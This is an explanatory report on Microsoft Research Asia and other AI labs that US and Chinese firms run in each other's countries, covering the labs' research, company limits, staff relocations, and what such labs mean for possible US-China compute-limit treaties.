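# Microsoft Research Asia and the AI labs that US and Chinese firms run in each other's countries

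## What these labs are and what it means to promise restraint

Microsoft Research Asia is Microsoft's research arm in the Asia-Pacific region. It opened in Beijing in 1998 and now also has staff in Shanghai, Hong Kong, Tokyo, Singapore and Vancouver, who work on subjects from the foundations of computing to AI for industry and science. ByteDance (the company behind TikTok), the online retailer Alibaba and other Chinese firms keep AI researchers in the United States. Large companies often do research abroad, but these labs now concern governments because Washington and Beijing treat AI as a race between them and have also begun to talk about limits on it, and some of the firms those limits would bind work in both countries.

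An overseas lab is a research site that a firm runs outside its home state, the country where it has its headquarters. The host state is the country where the lab is located. For Microsoft's Beijing lab, the home state is the United States and the host state is China; for a ByteDance research office in California, the roles are reversed. A third country is any state other than the United States and China, such as Canada or Singapore, where Microsoft Research Asia also has sites.

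Whether a site is a lab depends on the work people do there. In *Mapping U.S. Multinationals' Global AI R&D Activity*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Heston and Zwetsloot (2020) sort the work of company labs into basic research, which looks for foundational advances; applied research, which uses AI on known problems; and experimental development, which produces prototypes and products. A site where people do only development is a product engineering site rather than a lab. One example is the AI Innovation Center in Shanghai, which Microsoft set up with INESA, a state-owned enterprise, to develop AI products for the region.

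Sales offices are further still from research. The US database company Oracle has more than 30 offices in China, according to *US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China* (2026), a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. An office that sells and maintains software for Chinese customers is not an overseas lab, however many such offices a firm has. A rented data centre is not one either, since the firm renting the machines may employ nobody in the country where they are located. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips in data centres outside China where Chinese entities can rent computing power, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

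Research and engineering are harder to separate than these examples suggest. Amazon began moving its AI researchers into product teams in 2014, so it does AI research but has no labs to count. Heston and Zwetsloot found 62 AI labs at Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and in more than half of them people did at least two of the three kinds of work. They also accepted each company's own definition of a lab, so their count depends on the companies' labels as much as on their research.

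### Why firms do research abroad

Firms open AI labs abroad mainly to hire people. "We're basically going where the talent is," Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, said of a series of new AI labs, and Heston and Zwetsloot found that companies nearly always gave that reason. A Microsoft Research representative told them that the company was hiring researchers in China and India whom it would normally have hired in Redmond, Boston or New York, but who could not get US visas. Universities matter because they supply that talent, and 38 percent of the regions with an AI lab also had one of the world's top 50 AI universities. Firms also want to fit products to local customers, and some governments require a local presence for access to their market, though Heston and Zwetsloot saw little sign that this drove the opening of separate AI labs. Cost probably matters more than companies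 like to admit. In a 2013 survey by the US National Science Foundation, US information technology firms spent nearly twice as much per employee on research at home as on research abroad. Chinese firms look for people in much the same way. ByteDance Seed, which builds ByteDance's large AI models, advertises for ten top researchers "worldwide" to work on capabilities and safety together.

Both sets of labs began in a hopeful period. For decades US multinationals had done nearly all their research at home. Conversable Economist's *US Multinationals Expand their Foreign-based Research and Development* (2019) quotes the economists Lee Branstetter, Britta Glennon and J. Bradford Jensen, who write that these firms' foreign research had grown nearly fourfold since the late 1990s and had spread from a few rich countries, such as Germany and Japan, to much of the developing world. Microsoft opened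 its Beijing lab at the start of that expansion. Host countries had reason to welcome it, because Dachs's *Internationalisation of R&D*, a review of the economic literature, reports a consensus that they gain from foreign firms' research. In the 2010s, Chinese firms opened labs in the US too. The search company Baidu opened an AI lab in Silicon Valley in 2014, and Alibaba and Tencent opened American research offices within a few years.

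By the end of that decade, Washington had grown more wary of American research in China. Heston and Zwetsloot recount that in 2019 the highest-ranking US military officer accused Google of indirectly helping China's armed forces through its work in the country, a charge that Google disputes. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it has tightened those rules several times since. ITIF reports that IBM closed its Chinese research operation in 2025. Even so, US-owned businesses in China, across all industries, spent nearly $7 billion on research and development in 2023, up from just over $3 billion in 2014. ITIF wants American companies to stay in China and selects its evidence to support that view, but these figures come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

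### Models, compute and export controls

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights in small steps to improve the model's output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or modify it for their own purposes, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats the publication of weights as the central question in the debate over how open AI should be. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, but anyone with access to the finished weights can copy them to a storage device or send them over a network.

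Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

A frontier model is, roughly, an AI model among the most capable of its time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) compares several definitions and concludes that none is settled. Some governments define frontier models by a fixed amount of training compute. The companies that signed safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 defined them as models that match or exceed the most advanced models in existence. The choice of definition would matter in a treaty. An inspector can estimate compute from chips and electricity, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated as engineers learn to get more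 from the same compute. A definition based on ability keeps up with the technology but requires someone to measure ability.

An export control is a rule that requires permission to pass listed goods, software or know-how to foreigners. In November 2026, the most advanced AI chip that Chinese customers could buy under a US licence was the Nvidia H200, a second-tier chip. US law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"), so an engineer in California may need a licence to share certain chip designs with a Chinese colleague in the same office.

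### What a government could promise

A promise of restraint is one government's promise to another that certain AI work will not happen, or will happen only within limits. Governments that think AI is dangerous have a reason to seek such promises from each other, because stopping alone achieves little. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

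They propose a pause on training above a compute threshold, written out as a draft treaty with the United States and China as its leading members. The draft prohibits any training run of more than 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need approval and would train under monitoring. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The limit is severe enough to rule out repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24.

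The draft enforces the limit by barring anyone from keeping more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At their rated speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so someone cheating with a hidden cluster of that size could reach 10^24 operations by running it nonstop for about two years.

Other authors would set the bar much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which specify a compute threshold. Those four would ban training outright above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range that runs from halting the industry to barely affecting it.

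A government could also promise not to use AI models in some dangerous way, without restricting the models themselves. The closest thing to a US-Chinese promise of restraint is of this type. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The promise could fail for other reasons, but governments command their armed forces directly, so a company's research office abroad has little effect on whether they keep it.

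A duty to test before release would restrict developers less than a pause would. Each government would promise to bar companies under its authority from releasing a new frontier model until someone has tested it for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The weak point is the testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, calls the methods for measuring the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI "nascent", and two governments could meet the same duty with tests of very different rigour.

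So far, Washington and Beijing have mostly set up ways to talk about AI. At their September 2026 summit, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. Neither arrangement commits either country to any restraint. A compute limit or testing requirement between the two countries therefore remains hypothetical, as does any difficulty that overseas labs might cause for it.

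### Unwilling and unable

A government's promise is credible when the other side has reason to expect the government to keep it. A promise can fall short of this in two quite different ways.

The government may be unwilling to keep its promise, and may sign the pause and then pay for a secret training run because the prize is too tempting. Most thinking about arms control deals with this case, and the standard answer is to watch closely and make sure a country would lose more by cheating than it would gain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this answer to a pause on frontier AI. Cooperation can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs neither country more than it gains from the agreement. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that restarts in secret can reach the old frontier, and the less time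 the other has to respond. In Gan's worked example, cooperation holds until about month 19, and cheaper monitoring makes it last longer.

A government may also break its promise because it is unable to keep it. It signed in good faith and ordered the work to stop, but the people doing the work are beyond its reach. Punishment does not help much here, since threats cannot make a government use powers it lacks. From the outside, though, this breach looks the same as a deliberate one, so an unwilling government has good reason to claim that it was unable.

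Overseas labs raise the second problem. Suppose the United States and China both accept the 10^24 limit, and researchers at an American company's Beijing lab then help with a training run that exceeds it. US officials can give orders to the company's headquarters but cannot enter the Beijing lab. Chinese officials can enter it, but the company makes its decisions in the United States, and the chips may be in a third country.

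The wording of a treaty does not obviously settle which country would be in breach. Scher and colleagues' draft requires each party to prevent forbidden development "within their borders and jurisdictions". Work done in Beijing is within China's borders, but it is less clear whether the American government's jurisdiction extends to an American company's staff there. The draft requires a party to prevent the work as well as prohibit it, so a government whose ban was ignored would still be in breach.

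Labs like these seem to matter little to a limit on compute alone, because a lab is mainly people and inspectors can count chips wherever they are. The pause is mainly about chips, but the labs seem to matter more to the draft as a whole, because Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into better training methods, which would otherwise let developers get more and more out of the compute they are still allowed. That research needs far fewer chips, and it is the sort of work people in an overseas lab do.

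When a government promises restraint, a lab that one of its firms runs in the rival's country may put some of the promised conduct beyond that government's control. This happens only if people in the lab do work that the promise covers and the home government's orders fail to stop them. It isn't obvious that either condition holds.

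## Microsoft's Beijing lab and the limits on its work

Microsoft's Beijing lab is the best-known research site that an American company runs in China. Computer scientists around the world use its published research, and Microsoft has told the US Senate in writing what the lab's researchers may not do. This makes it the easiest overseas lab to check for the kind of work that a promise of restraint would cover.

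### The lab's history and research

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, first visited China in 1994 and met President Jiang Zemin. In 1998 Gates appointed Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born AI researcher, to build a research lab in Beijing, which opened as Microsoft Research China. Gates described it as a way to tap the country's "deep pool of intellectual talent", according to the New York Times article *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* (Weise, Metz and McCabe, 2024). Few foreign companies did research there at the time. The Abacus, a newsletter about AI in Asia, cites Chinese Commerce Ministry figures showing that fewer than 20 multinationals had research institutions in China before 1997. By 2005 there were 750.

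Over the years Microsoft hired hundreds of researchers for the lab, many of them at the top of their field. They worked on getting computers to recognize speech, interpret images (computer vision) and understand ordinary language. Lee later left for Google and now runs a venture capital firm. Hsiao-Wuen Hon led the lab for 14 years, until Microsoft Research appointed Lidong Zhou, who still runs it.

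The lab's most influential result, from 2015, concerns how to train very deep neural networks. A neural network passes data through a stack of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. In the early 2010s, researchers improved image recognition largely by stacking more layers, but past a certain depth, results got worse. The deeper networks made more mistakes even on the images they were trained on, so the problem was not that they had memorised those images. The training procedure could not find good settings for so many layers.

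Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun at the Beijing lab got around the problem in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Normally a block of layers has to turn its input x directly into the desired output H(x). They added a shortcut that carries x past the block and adds it back at the end. The layers then only have to learn the difference, or residual, F(x) = H(x) − x, and the block outputs F(x) + x. If a block isn't useful, training can push F(x) towards zero so that x passes through unchanged, which means extra layers should do no harm.

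They tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Without shortcuts, going from 18 layers to 34 raised the error rate from 27.9 to 28.5 percent. With shortcuts, the same change lowered it from 27.9 to 25.0 percent. Their deepest network for this task had 152 layers but needed only 11.3 billion operations per image, compared with 15.3 billion for a leading 16-layer network from the year before. A combination of these residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet competition. Two years later, researchers at Google put the same kind of shortcut into the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, so both American and Chinese chatbots now use an idea from the Beijing lab.

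In 2026 Microsoft Research Asia lists five research areas. The two broadest are the foundations of computing and what it calls "intelligent interactions". Another covers multimodal systems, which combine text with images or sound, and the remaining two deal with AI's place in society and its uses in industry and science. Three of its six sites are in China, including Hong Kong as well as Beijing and Shanghai, and the other three are outside both China and the US. Microsoft still lists the Shanghai site, which is in the Xuhui district. Chen's *Microsoft shutters AI lab in Shanghai, signalling a broader pullback from China* describes the early 2025 closure of a different Shanghai lab, the IoT & AI Insider Lab in the Zhangjiang technology zone.

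Microsoft's job advertisements give a better idea of current work than the list of areas does. A September 2026 posting, Microsoft Research Asia's *Senior/Principal Researcher* (2026), lists Beijing and Shanghai as the lab's major sites and advertises a job in Hong Kong working on multimodal foundation models and agentic AI. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses, and agentic AI systems carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Both subjects are central to frontier AI. A Microsoft Research advertisement from November 2025 was for foundation model researchers in Singapore. Neither posting gives the size of the models, and researchers can do useful work on foundation models with small ones.

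### How many people work there

The lab had about 200 people, at least in early 2024, though some reports say 800. The lower figure comes from Weise and colleagues, whose sources at Microsoft told them that US officials had asked whether keeping "a 200-person advanced technologies lab" in China was tenable.

The South China Morning Post (2024), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in May 2024 Microsoft offered transfers abroad to 700 to 800 of its employees in China, most of whom worked on machine learning. Most of these offers must have gone to people outside the lab, which has 200 staff. Microsoft employs many engineers in China who build products, and the lab is only one part of its Asia-Pacific research and development group. In September 2026 Microsoft appointed Zhang Qi, the head of its internet engineering centre in Asia, as the group's new chair, according to 新浪财经 (Sina Finance),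 in *微软公司任命张祺为微软亚太研发集团主席* (2026).

The better figure is nearly three years old and is not an official headcount, and Weise and colleagues do not say whether it includes interns or staff in Shanghai. Microsoft has since moved some researchers abroad, so the number in Beijing may well be lower now.

### The limits, one by one

Microsoft chose most of the limits itself. Its president, Brad Smith (2023), told senators in written answers that the company's AI work in China was subject to controls beyond those required by US export rules and other laws. Because these extra controls are company policy, Microsoft can change them whenever it likes.

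The limit closest to frontier AI concerns GPT-4, which Microsoft's partner OpenAI released in March 2023. Researchers in China could not join the small Microsoft teams that had early access to the model, according to people who spoke to Weise and colleagues, so they missed the chance to study its abilities before outsiders could. They could still study published models and build their own.

The restriction probably went further than one model. Two people told Weise and colleagues that researchers at the lab's Vancouver site could freely use computing power and OpenAI systems, which implies that those in China could not. Some of the limits come from the US government. A Reuters report of August 2026, which the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard printed as *Microsoft retreats in China but AI boom helps it keep a window open*, attributes the restricted access of Microsoft's engineers in China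 to US export controls on chips and AI models. Yet Microsoft sells Chinese companies access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Customers who query a model over the internet don't get its weights and learn little about how OpenAI built it. Microsoft presumably wanted to protect knowledge of unreleased systems, since it was willing to sell access to finished ones.

**Quantum computing.** Quantum computers can do certain calculations that ordinary machines cannot, and governments worry mainly that a large one could break much of the encryption in use today. Accounts differ on how strictly Microsoft limits this work. The company told Weise and colleagues that the lab had "restrictions" on quantum work, while Reuters reports that Smith told US lawmakers in 2023 that Microsoft did no quantum research in China at all. Smith does not mention the subject in his written answers. Either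 way, the limit has almost no bearing on a promise about AI, because training a frontier model does not require a quantum computer.

**Facial recognition.** The lab helped pioneer facial recognition, and some of its former researchers helped found Megvii, whose software contributed to China's national surveillance system. Microsoft now restricts work on the technology at the lab. Smith's written answers describe something narrower than a ban, because the sentence that mentions facial recognition is about collaborations with people outside Microsoft and does not address what the lab's own staff may do among themselves.

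A bigger gap is that the limit covers one use of a method, not the method itself. A residual network that learns to tell dogs from cats can learn to tell faces apart if someone trains it on photographs of faces. Research on general image recognition is still permitted, and anyone who reads the papers can apply it to faces. Microsoft also cannot always tell who has used what it publishes. Senators asked how often people in China had accessed its MS Celeb database, a collection of photographs of well-known people that researchers used to train facial recognition systems. Smith replied that Microsoft had retired the database in 2019 and kept no data on where its users were.

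**Synthetic media** means pictures, sound or video that a computer has generated or altered, including fake recordings of real people. In his answers, Smith mentioned it in the same sentence as facial recognition, with the same focus on collaborations. It is hard to see where the line falls in practice, because many models that interpret images can also produce them, and multimodal research is one of the lab's five areas. Smith did not explain how Microsoft decides when a multimodal project counts as synthetic media.

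Smith gave the most detail about universities with military ties. The lab does no joint research with students or staff of Chinese military institutes and gives them no internships, fellowships or research grants. It also does not partner with academics in China whose employer is on either of two US Commerce Department lists. The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. The Unverified List names organisations whose trustworthiness US officials have been unable to confirm.

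Weise and colleagues describe a wider rule, under which Microsoft also refuses to hire people from universities affiliated with China's military. Smith's answers do not mention permanent jobs, and for universities on the two lists they mention only employees, so a student at one might still be eligible for an internship. The rule also depends on Washington keeping its lists up to date, and it does not cover a researcher from an unlisted university who joins a military institute after leaving the lab.

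Each of these limits concerns a subject, a partner or a particular model that belongs to someone else. As Microsoft describes them, none restricts how large a model the lab may train or stops its researchers from looking for better training methods. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, would restrict research that gets more out of the same compute. Residual networks, which made fewer errors with less arithmetic, are a fair example of such research. Microsoft's limits would have allowed that project as long as none of its researchers had ties to the universities the limits cover.

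Smith also defended the lab by saying that its research "is made public and freely available globally". This is a reasonable answer to the worry that China gets something the United States does not, although Microsoft also uses the lab's work in its own products and will not publish all of that work. But under a treaty that restricted research into training methods, publishing a forbidden result would make matters worse, because everyone would have it at once.

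So the lab meets one of the conditions for a problem, because its researchers may do, and have done, the kind of work that the stricter proposals would cover. A treaty that limited only very large training runs would affect them much less.

### The debate over closing it

US officials privately questioned Microsoft about the lab while the Biden administration was drafting a ban on American investment in Chinese companies that build militarily useful technology, Weise and colleagues report. People familiar with the discussions said that Chinese agents could hack or infiltrate the lab, or that its researchers could leave for Chinese companies that work closely with the government. Weise and colleagues call these risks hypothetical. No case of infiltration is known, but researchers have left the lab, some of them for senior posts at Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

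Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants the lab closed. At a Senate hearing on AI in September 2023, he raised national security and China's use of facial recognition against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Smith disputed the suggestion that Microsoft had become a "revolving door", according to a press article that the blog Awesome Capital reproduced as *Microsoft's cozy AI ties with China* (2023). The day after the Times published its article, Hawley posted what he thought Microsoft should do with the lab: "Easy. Shut it down." International Business Times UK's *Microsoft's Beijing AI Lab Faces Mounting Pressure Amid US-China Tech War* (2024) reproduces the post, in which Hawley also rejected any American partnership with China on AI.

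Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House select committee on China, argued that sharing AI capabilities with China gave up an economic advantage and would probably erode a military one in time. Better limits could in principle satisfy Gallagher, because the harm he described depends on how much useful knowledge reaches China, but they could not satisfy Hawley, who objects to the partnership itself.

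Microsoft's best-known figures, however, supported the lab. Gates has long backed it and remains in regular contact with the company's executives. In June 2023 he travelled to Beijing, where President Xi Jinping called him the first American friend he had met that year. Peter Lee, who leads Microsoft Research, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, argued that the lab had produced critical breakthroughs. Smith also backed it, with conditions, saying that "guardrails and controls are critical, while engagement remains vital."

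Smith also often pointed out that China brings in only about 1.5 percent of Microsoft's sales, or roughly $3.2 billion of the $212 billion total for the year before the Senate hearing. The small share helps Microsoft answer the accusation that it puts profit ahead of national security, but it also means the company would lose little by leaving. Reuters reports that Microsoft considered quitting the Chinese market altogether in 2023 because some executives thought it carried too much political risk for too little return.

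Microsoft stayed partly because Chinese firms with business overseas, such as ByteDance, were good customers, and partly because it wanted access to Chinese engineers. The Standard also reports that Microsoft considered shutting the lab but decided to relocate some of its top people instead.

Peter Lee had denied this in January 2024, telling the Times, "There has been no discussion or advocacy to close Microsoft Research Asia." But four current or former employees told the Times for the same article that the idea of shutting or moving the lab had come up, and that the company's leaders supported keeping it in China. Two people told Reuters much the same more than two years later. Lee's denial carries some weight because Lee spoke on the record and the others did not, but Lee also had a staff to reassure. When Reuters asked about the deliberations, a Microsoft spokesperson did not address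 them. Most likely, executives did discuss closing the lab but nobody with the power to order it pressed hard for it.

The effect of closing the lab depends on where its researchers would go. If they moved to the United States, Hawley's plan would deprive China of a strong research group. But most would probably stay, since only about a third of the engineers offered transfers in 2024 accepted, and many of the senior ones took jobs at Chinese universities and companies instead. The researchers who stayed would no longer be bound by Microsoft's limits, and could work on facial recognition or with military institutes if their new employers wished. Hawley's post does not mention this drawback. He could consistently reply that what they do next is China's business, and that American companies should not pay for Chinese research.

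Closing the lab would have a clearer effect on a promise of restraint. Its researchers would no longer be working for an American company under Chinese jurisdiction, so Washington could not be blamed for what they did. The work might continue in Beijing, but China alone would be responsible for it.

Congress returned to the subject in June 2024, at a House hearing about Chinese hackers who had broken into US government email through Microsoft's systems. The committee's chairman, Mark Green, called Microsoft's presence in China "one of my biggest concerns" (The Washington Times, 2024). Smith replied that the company was reducing its engineering presence there (Insurance Journal, 2024), which would not necessarily mean reducing the research lab. He also gave reasons to stay in China (Feng, 2024).

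### Compute, weights and outside checks

Neither Smith's written answers nor the Times and Reuters reports give the amount of compute the lab can use, which anyone relying on Microsoft's limits would need to know. The contrast with Vancouver suggests that researchers in Beijing have less compute. But engineers can run jobs over a network on machines in another country, so a count of the chips in the building could miss most of what the lab uses. A group that trains its own foundation models would probably need more chips than the draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities, so inspectors would want to know which data centres it used and who kept the records.

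Access to weights is just as uncertain. Excluding researchers from the early GPT-4 teams kept them from trying the model before its release, but it does not settle whether anyone in Beijing can now copy the weights of a model that Microsoft built itself or holds under its partnership with OpenAI. Smith did describe how Microsoft handles records of conversations with its Bing chatbot. Engineers outside the United States have no standing access to records that carry users' names, but they may get records without account details when a task requires it. A similar rule for weights could require a named approver for each request and a log of every copy. Smith did not describe one in his answers, though senators had not asked about weights.

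Smith also did not mention anyone outside Microsoft who checks that the lab respects its limits. The company accepts outside scrutiny on other matters. Twice a year it publishes a count of government requests for customer data, which allowed Smith to tell senators that Microsoft had rejected all 25 requests from Chinese law enforcement in 2021 and 2022. At the House hearing, Smith said Microsoft had invited the US government's cybersecurity agency to send a team to its headquarters to examine its security reforms in detail. Inspecting the lab's project lists and partnerships would take much less work.

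Microsoft came closest to a commitment at the end of that hearing, when Representative Bennie Thompson asked whether the company would carry out an "on-going and transparent evaluation of risk" from business ventures and adversarial nations. "Yes, I think we need to," Smith answered, according to the record published by the U.S. Congress. He did not specify who would do the evaluating or who would see the results. If Microsoft evaluates itself and reports to Congress, American officials may learn enough to trust it, but Chinese officials would have only the word of an American company and its government.

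## Moving researchers out of China, 2023 to 2026

Microsoft gives outsiders little way to check what its Beijing researchers do, but it can control sensitive work more directly by moving the people who do it. A researcher who transfers from Beijing to Vancouver keeps the same employer and perhaps the same project, but Chinese officials can no longer enter the office, and Microsoft has less reason to withhold computing power or unreleased models. If firms could move nearly all their overseas researchers quickly, overseas labs would do little to undermine a government's promise of restraint, because the government could tell its firms to bring the work out before it signed.

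Microsoft has been trying to move staff out of China since 2023, and its experience suggests that this is hard. Press reports make it look simpler than it was because they often combine the lab's roughly 200 researchers with the far larger number of engineers who build and run products. In September 2022 Microsoft disclosed that it had 9,000 employees in China, more than 80 percent of them software engineers or research and development staff, according to Dao Insights, a site that covers Chinese business. On those figures, the lab makes up less than 3 percent of Microsoft's technical staff there. Microsoft lists the lab separately from units such as the Software Technology Center Asia, which works on Windows, Teams and Outlook.

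Microsoft's engineers and the lab's researchers do work together. Zhang Qi, who now chairs Microsoft's Asia-Pacific research and development group, built several of its engineering teams and worked with the lab to turn research into products, according to Caijing's *微软亚太研发集团主席换届* (2026). Still, news that Microsoft has asked hundreds of AI staff to leave China is weak evidence about the lab, because those staff may include engineers on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, who know a lot about running large training jobs but have never published a paper.

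### The Vancouver lab

In June 2023 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft Research Asia had begun applying for visas to move some of its top AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver. China Economic Review's *Microsoft shift AI experts out of China* summarises the article. Four people with knowledge of the plans told the newspaper they expected the move to affect 20 to 40 staff. Researchers were calling it the "Vancouver Plan". A person close to Microsoft said that fewer Chinese staff would move that year.

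Microsoft disputed the report, saying that the number was wrong and that there was no such plan, according to Business2Community. But it confirmed that it was opening a Vancouver lab, which would be grouped organisationally with the Beijing lab and staffed from sites around the world, including China, according to TechNode's *Microsoft to move top AI experts from China to lab in Canada* (2023). The disagreement was about how many people would come from Beijing, and perhaps about whether the aim was to get them out of China.

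Later reporting fits the newspaper's account better than the denial. Reuters' sources also spoke of top researchers relocating, and The Next Web's *Microsoft cuts hundreds of Azure jobs in China* lists the transfers to Vancouver among the steps Microsoft has taken. Neither gives a number. If 20 to 40 people did go, the lab lost roughly 10 to 20 percent of its staff. JW Insights' *Microsoft plans to move top AI experts from China to Canada*, relaying the Financial Times, said the move threatened to "gut" a training ground for Chinese technology talent. That seems too strong for a loss of this size, unless the people who left were training everyone else, which they may have been, since Microsoft was moving its best researchers.

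Microsoft has not published how many researchers it asked to move or how many refused, so outsiders cannot calculate an acceptance rate for the lab, the group most relevant to a promise about AI research.

The move gave Microsoft more control, which is probably why the Vancouver researchers had freer access to computing power and OpenAI's systems. Microsoft Research now lists the Vancouver lab's main subjects as using large language models to design and run AI infrastructure, and foundation models for cloud systems. Better infrastructure can get more out of the same chips, so this work is close to the research that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would restrict.

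It is less clear what Washington gained. American officials have no more right to enter an office in Vancouver than one in Beijing, although they can expect more help from the Canadian government than from the Chinese one. Microsoft may have chosen Canada for practical reasons, because some of the Chinese researchers it wanted in earlier years could not get US visas. If Washington ordered US firms to move their AI researchers to the United States, its own immigration rules might keep the researchers out.

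### The transfer offers of 2024

A year later, in mid-May 2024, Microsoft made a much larger offer, this time to engineers. It invited staff in China to transfer to the United States, Ireland, Australia or New Zealand. Business Standard's *Microsoft asks 700-800 China staff in AI ops, cloud computing to relocate* (2024), which carries a Reuters report, describes them as mostly engineers of Chinese nationality who worked on machine learning and other cloud computing projects.

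The timing suggested a political motive. The Biden administration had just raised tariffs on Chinese computer chips and other goods. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that the Commerce Department was considering limits on the export of closed AI models, whose developers keep the software and training data private. Microsoft gave no such reason, calling the offer "an optional internal transfer opportunity" and a regular part of managing a global business.

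Staff had a little over three weeks, until 7 June, to decide. In *Microsoft asks China-based AI workers to move overseas amid rising US-China tensions*, Feng and Pan cite a source who said that staff could refuse and stay with the China team. One source also said that Microsoft had stopped hiring in the country. Microsoft told the state-run newspaper China Daily that people who stayed could keep their current positions. Dao Insights reports that some employees called the offer a "layoff in disguise", and that a few used Maimai, a Chinese professional network, to look for a partner among their Azure colleagues to move abroad with.

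Staff had some reason to worry. According to online posts collected in *Relocation of Microsoft's Chinese AI Team Won't Impact Related Operations in China* (Lu, 2024), Microsoft was moving whole teams, with the machine learning teams going to Seattle and Azure platform staff to Australia. An insider told Lu that most of the staff concerned could move to other positions at Microsoft. That is a weaker assurance than the one in China Daily, because an engineer whose team has left for Seattle may still have a job in Beijing but no longer have the same work.

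None of these reports names Microsoft Research Asia among the teams that received offers. Some of its researchers may have received one, but the press described the programme as one for cloud and machine learning engineers.

Reports of the number of offers differ by a factor of ten.

| Number of offers | Who reported it | Basis | Staff covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 | Lu, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, May 2024 | Social media posts | Employees in China, including some on AI teams such as Azure Machine Learning |
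| 700 to 800 | The Wall Street Journal, May 2024, as relayed by Business Standard | People familiar with the matter | Staff in machine learning and other cloud work |
| 1,000, of whom about a third accepted | Reuters, August 2026 | Company sources; Microsoft confirmed the offers but gave no details | "Top engineers", during 2024 |

The lowest figure is probably an undercount. Lu based it on what people had posted the day before, and employees who received an email could see that colleagues on their team had received it too, but not how many other teams had. One of the people Lu contacted knew about the offer only through a relative, whose team was going to Ireland. Chinese state media had their own reasons to prefer a small number, and called rumours of a "collective relocation to the US" exaggerated, according to Semafor's *Microsoft's offer to relocate China workers could hit Beijing's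 AI ambitions*.

The two larger figures are easier to reconcile, because the Journal counted offers that Microsoft made in a single week and Reuters counted offers for the year. The Reuters report, which Calcalist's *Microsoft once saw China as unthinkable to leave* retells, gives the destinations as the United States and three other Western countries, matching the Journal's list. Most likely the two newsrooms were describing the same programme, and either Microsoft made more offers after May or Reuters's sources rounded up two years later. The exact number is still uncertain, as SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft offers overseas transfers to China-based cloud and AI staff* (2024) noted at the time, but 700 to 1,000 is a reasonable estimate. Even 1,000 would be about a ninth of Microsoft's 2022 workforce in China, which fits the company's description of "a subset of employees".

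If a third accepted, roughly 230 to 330 engineers agreed to go. Fewer may have arrived, because each needed a visa, although Microsoft offered to arrange those.

### The people who stayed

The senior engineers who left for Chinese universities and companies could continue advanced research there and stay near their families, the sources told Reuters. Reuters did not report how many left, and some of those who declined presumably kept their jobs at Microsoft.

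The relocation offers were not the only cause of the departures. Microsoft was already losing people to Chinese firms in the mid-2010s, when about 17 percent of its staff in China left each year. Alain Crozier, who ran its China business until 2021, told Reuters that the company had reduced this to below 10 percent by expanding work with customers such as ByteDance and giving employees chances to work globally. By 2024 US export controls were restricting what engineers in China could use, and a Microsoft job in Beijing had lost some of its appeal. The offers also set a deadline for engineers who might have resigned anyway to consider leaving.

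Commentators in 2023 and 2024 mostly worried that China would lose engineers. Semafor reports that the Wall Street Journal saw an "indirect risk for China's AI aspirations" if Microsoft's staff moved abroad and stayed there. But Semafor also cites the think tank MacroPolo's finding that more Chinese AI researchers were staying at home than in 2019, although the United States was still the top destination for those who went abroad to work. Microsoft's results are closer to MacroPolo's trend than to the Journal's warning. China lost perhaps 300 engineers to Microsoft's foreign offices, while Chinese employers gained an unknown number of senior ones.

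This is a problem for any plan to regain control by ordering people out of China. Suppose Washington told American firms to remove their AI researchers from China before a treaty took effect, and the researchers responded as the engineers did. In a lab of 200, about 67 people would move abroad and remain under the company's full control. The other 133 would be outside its control and looking for work in Beijing, where Chinese firms would be the obvious employers.

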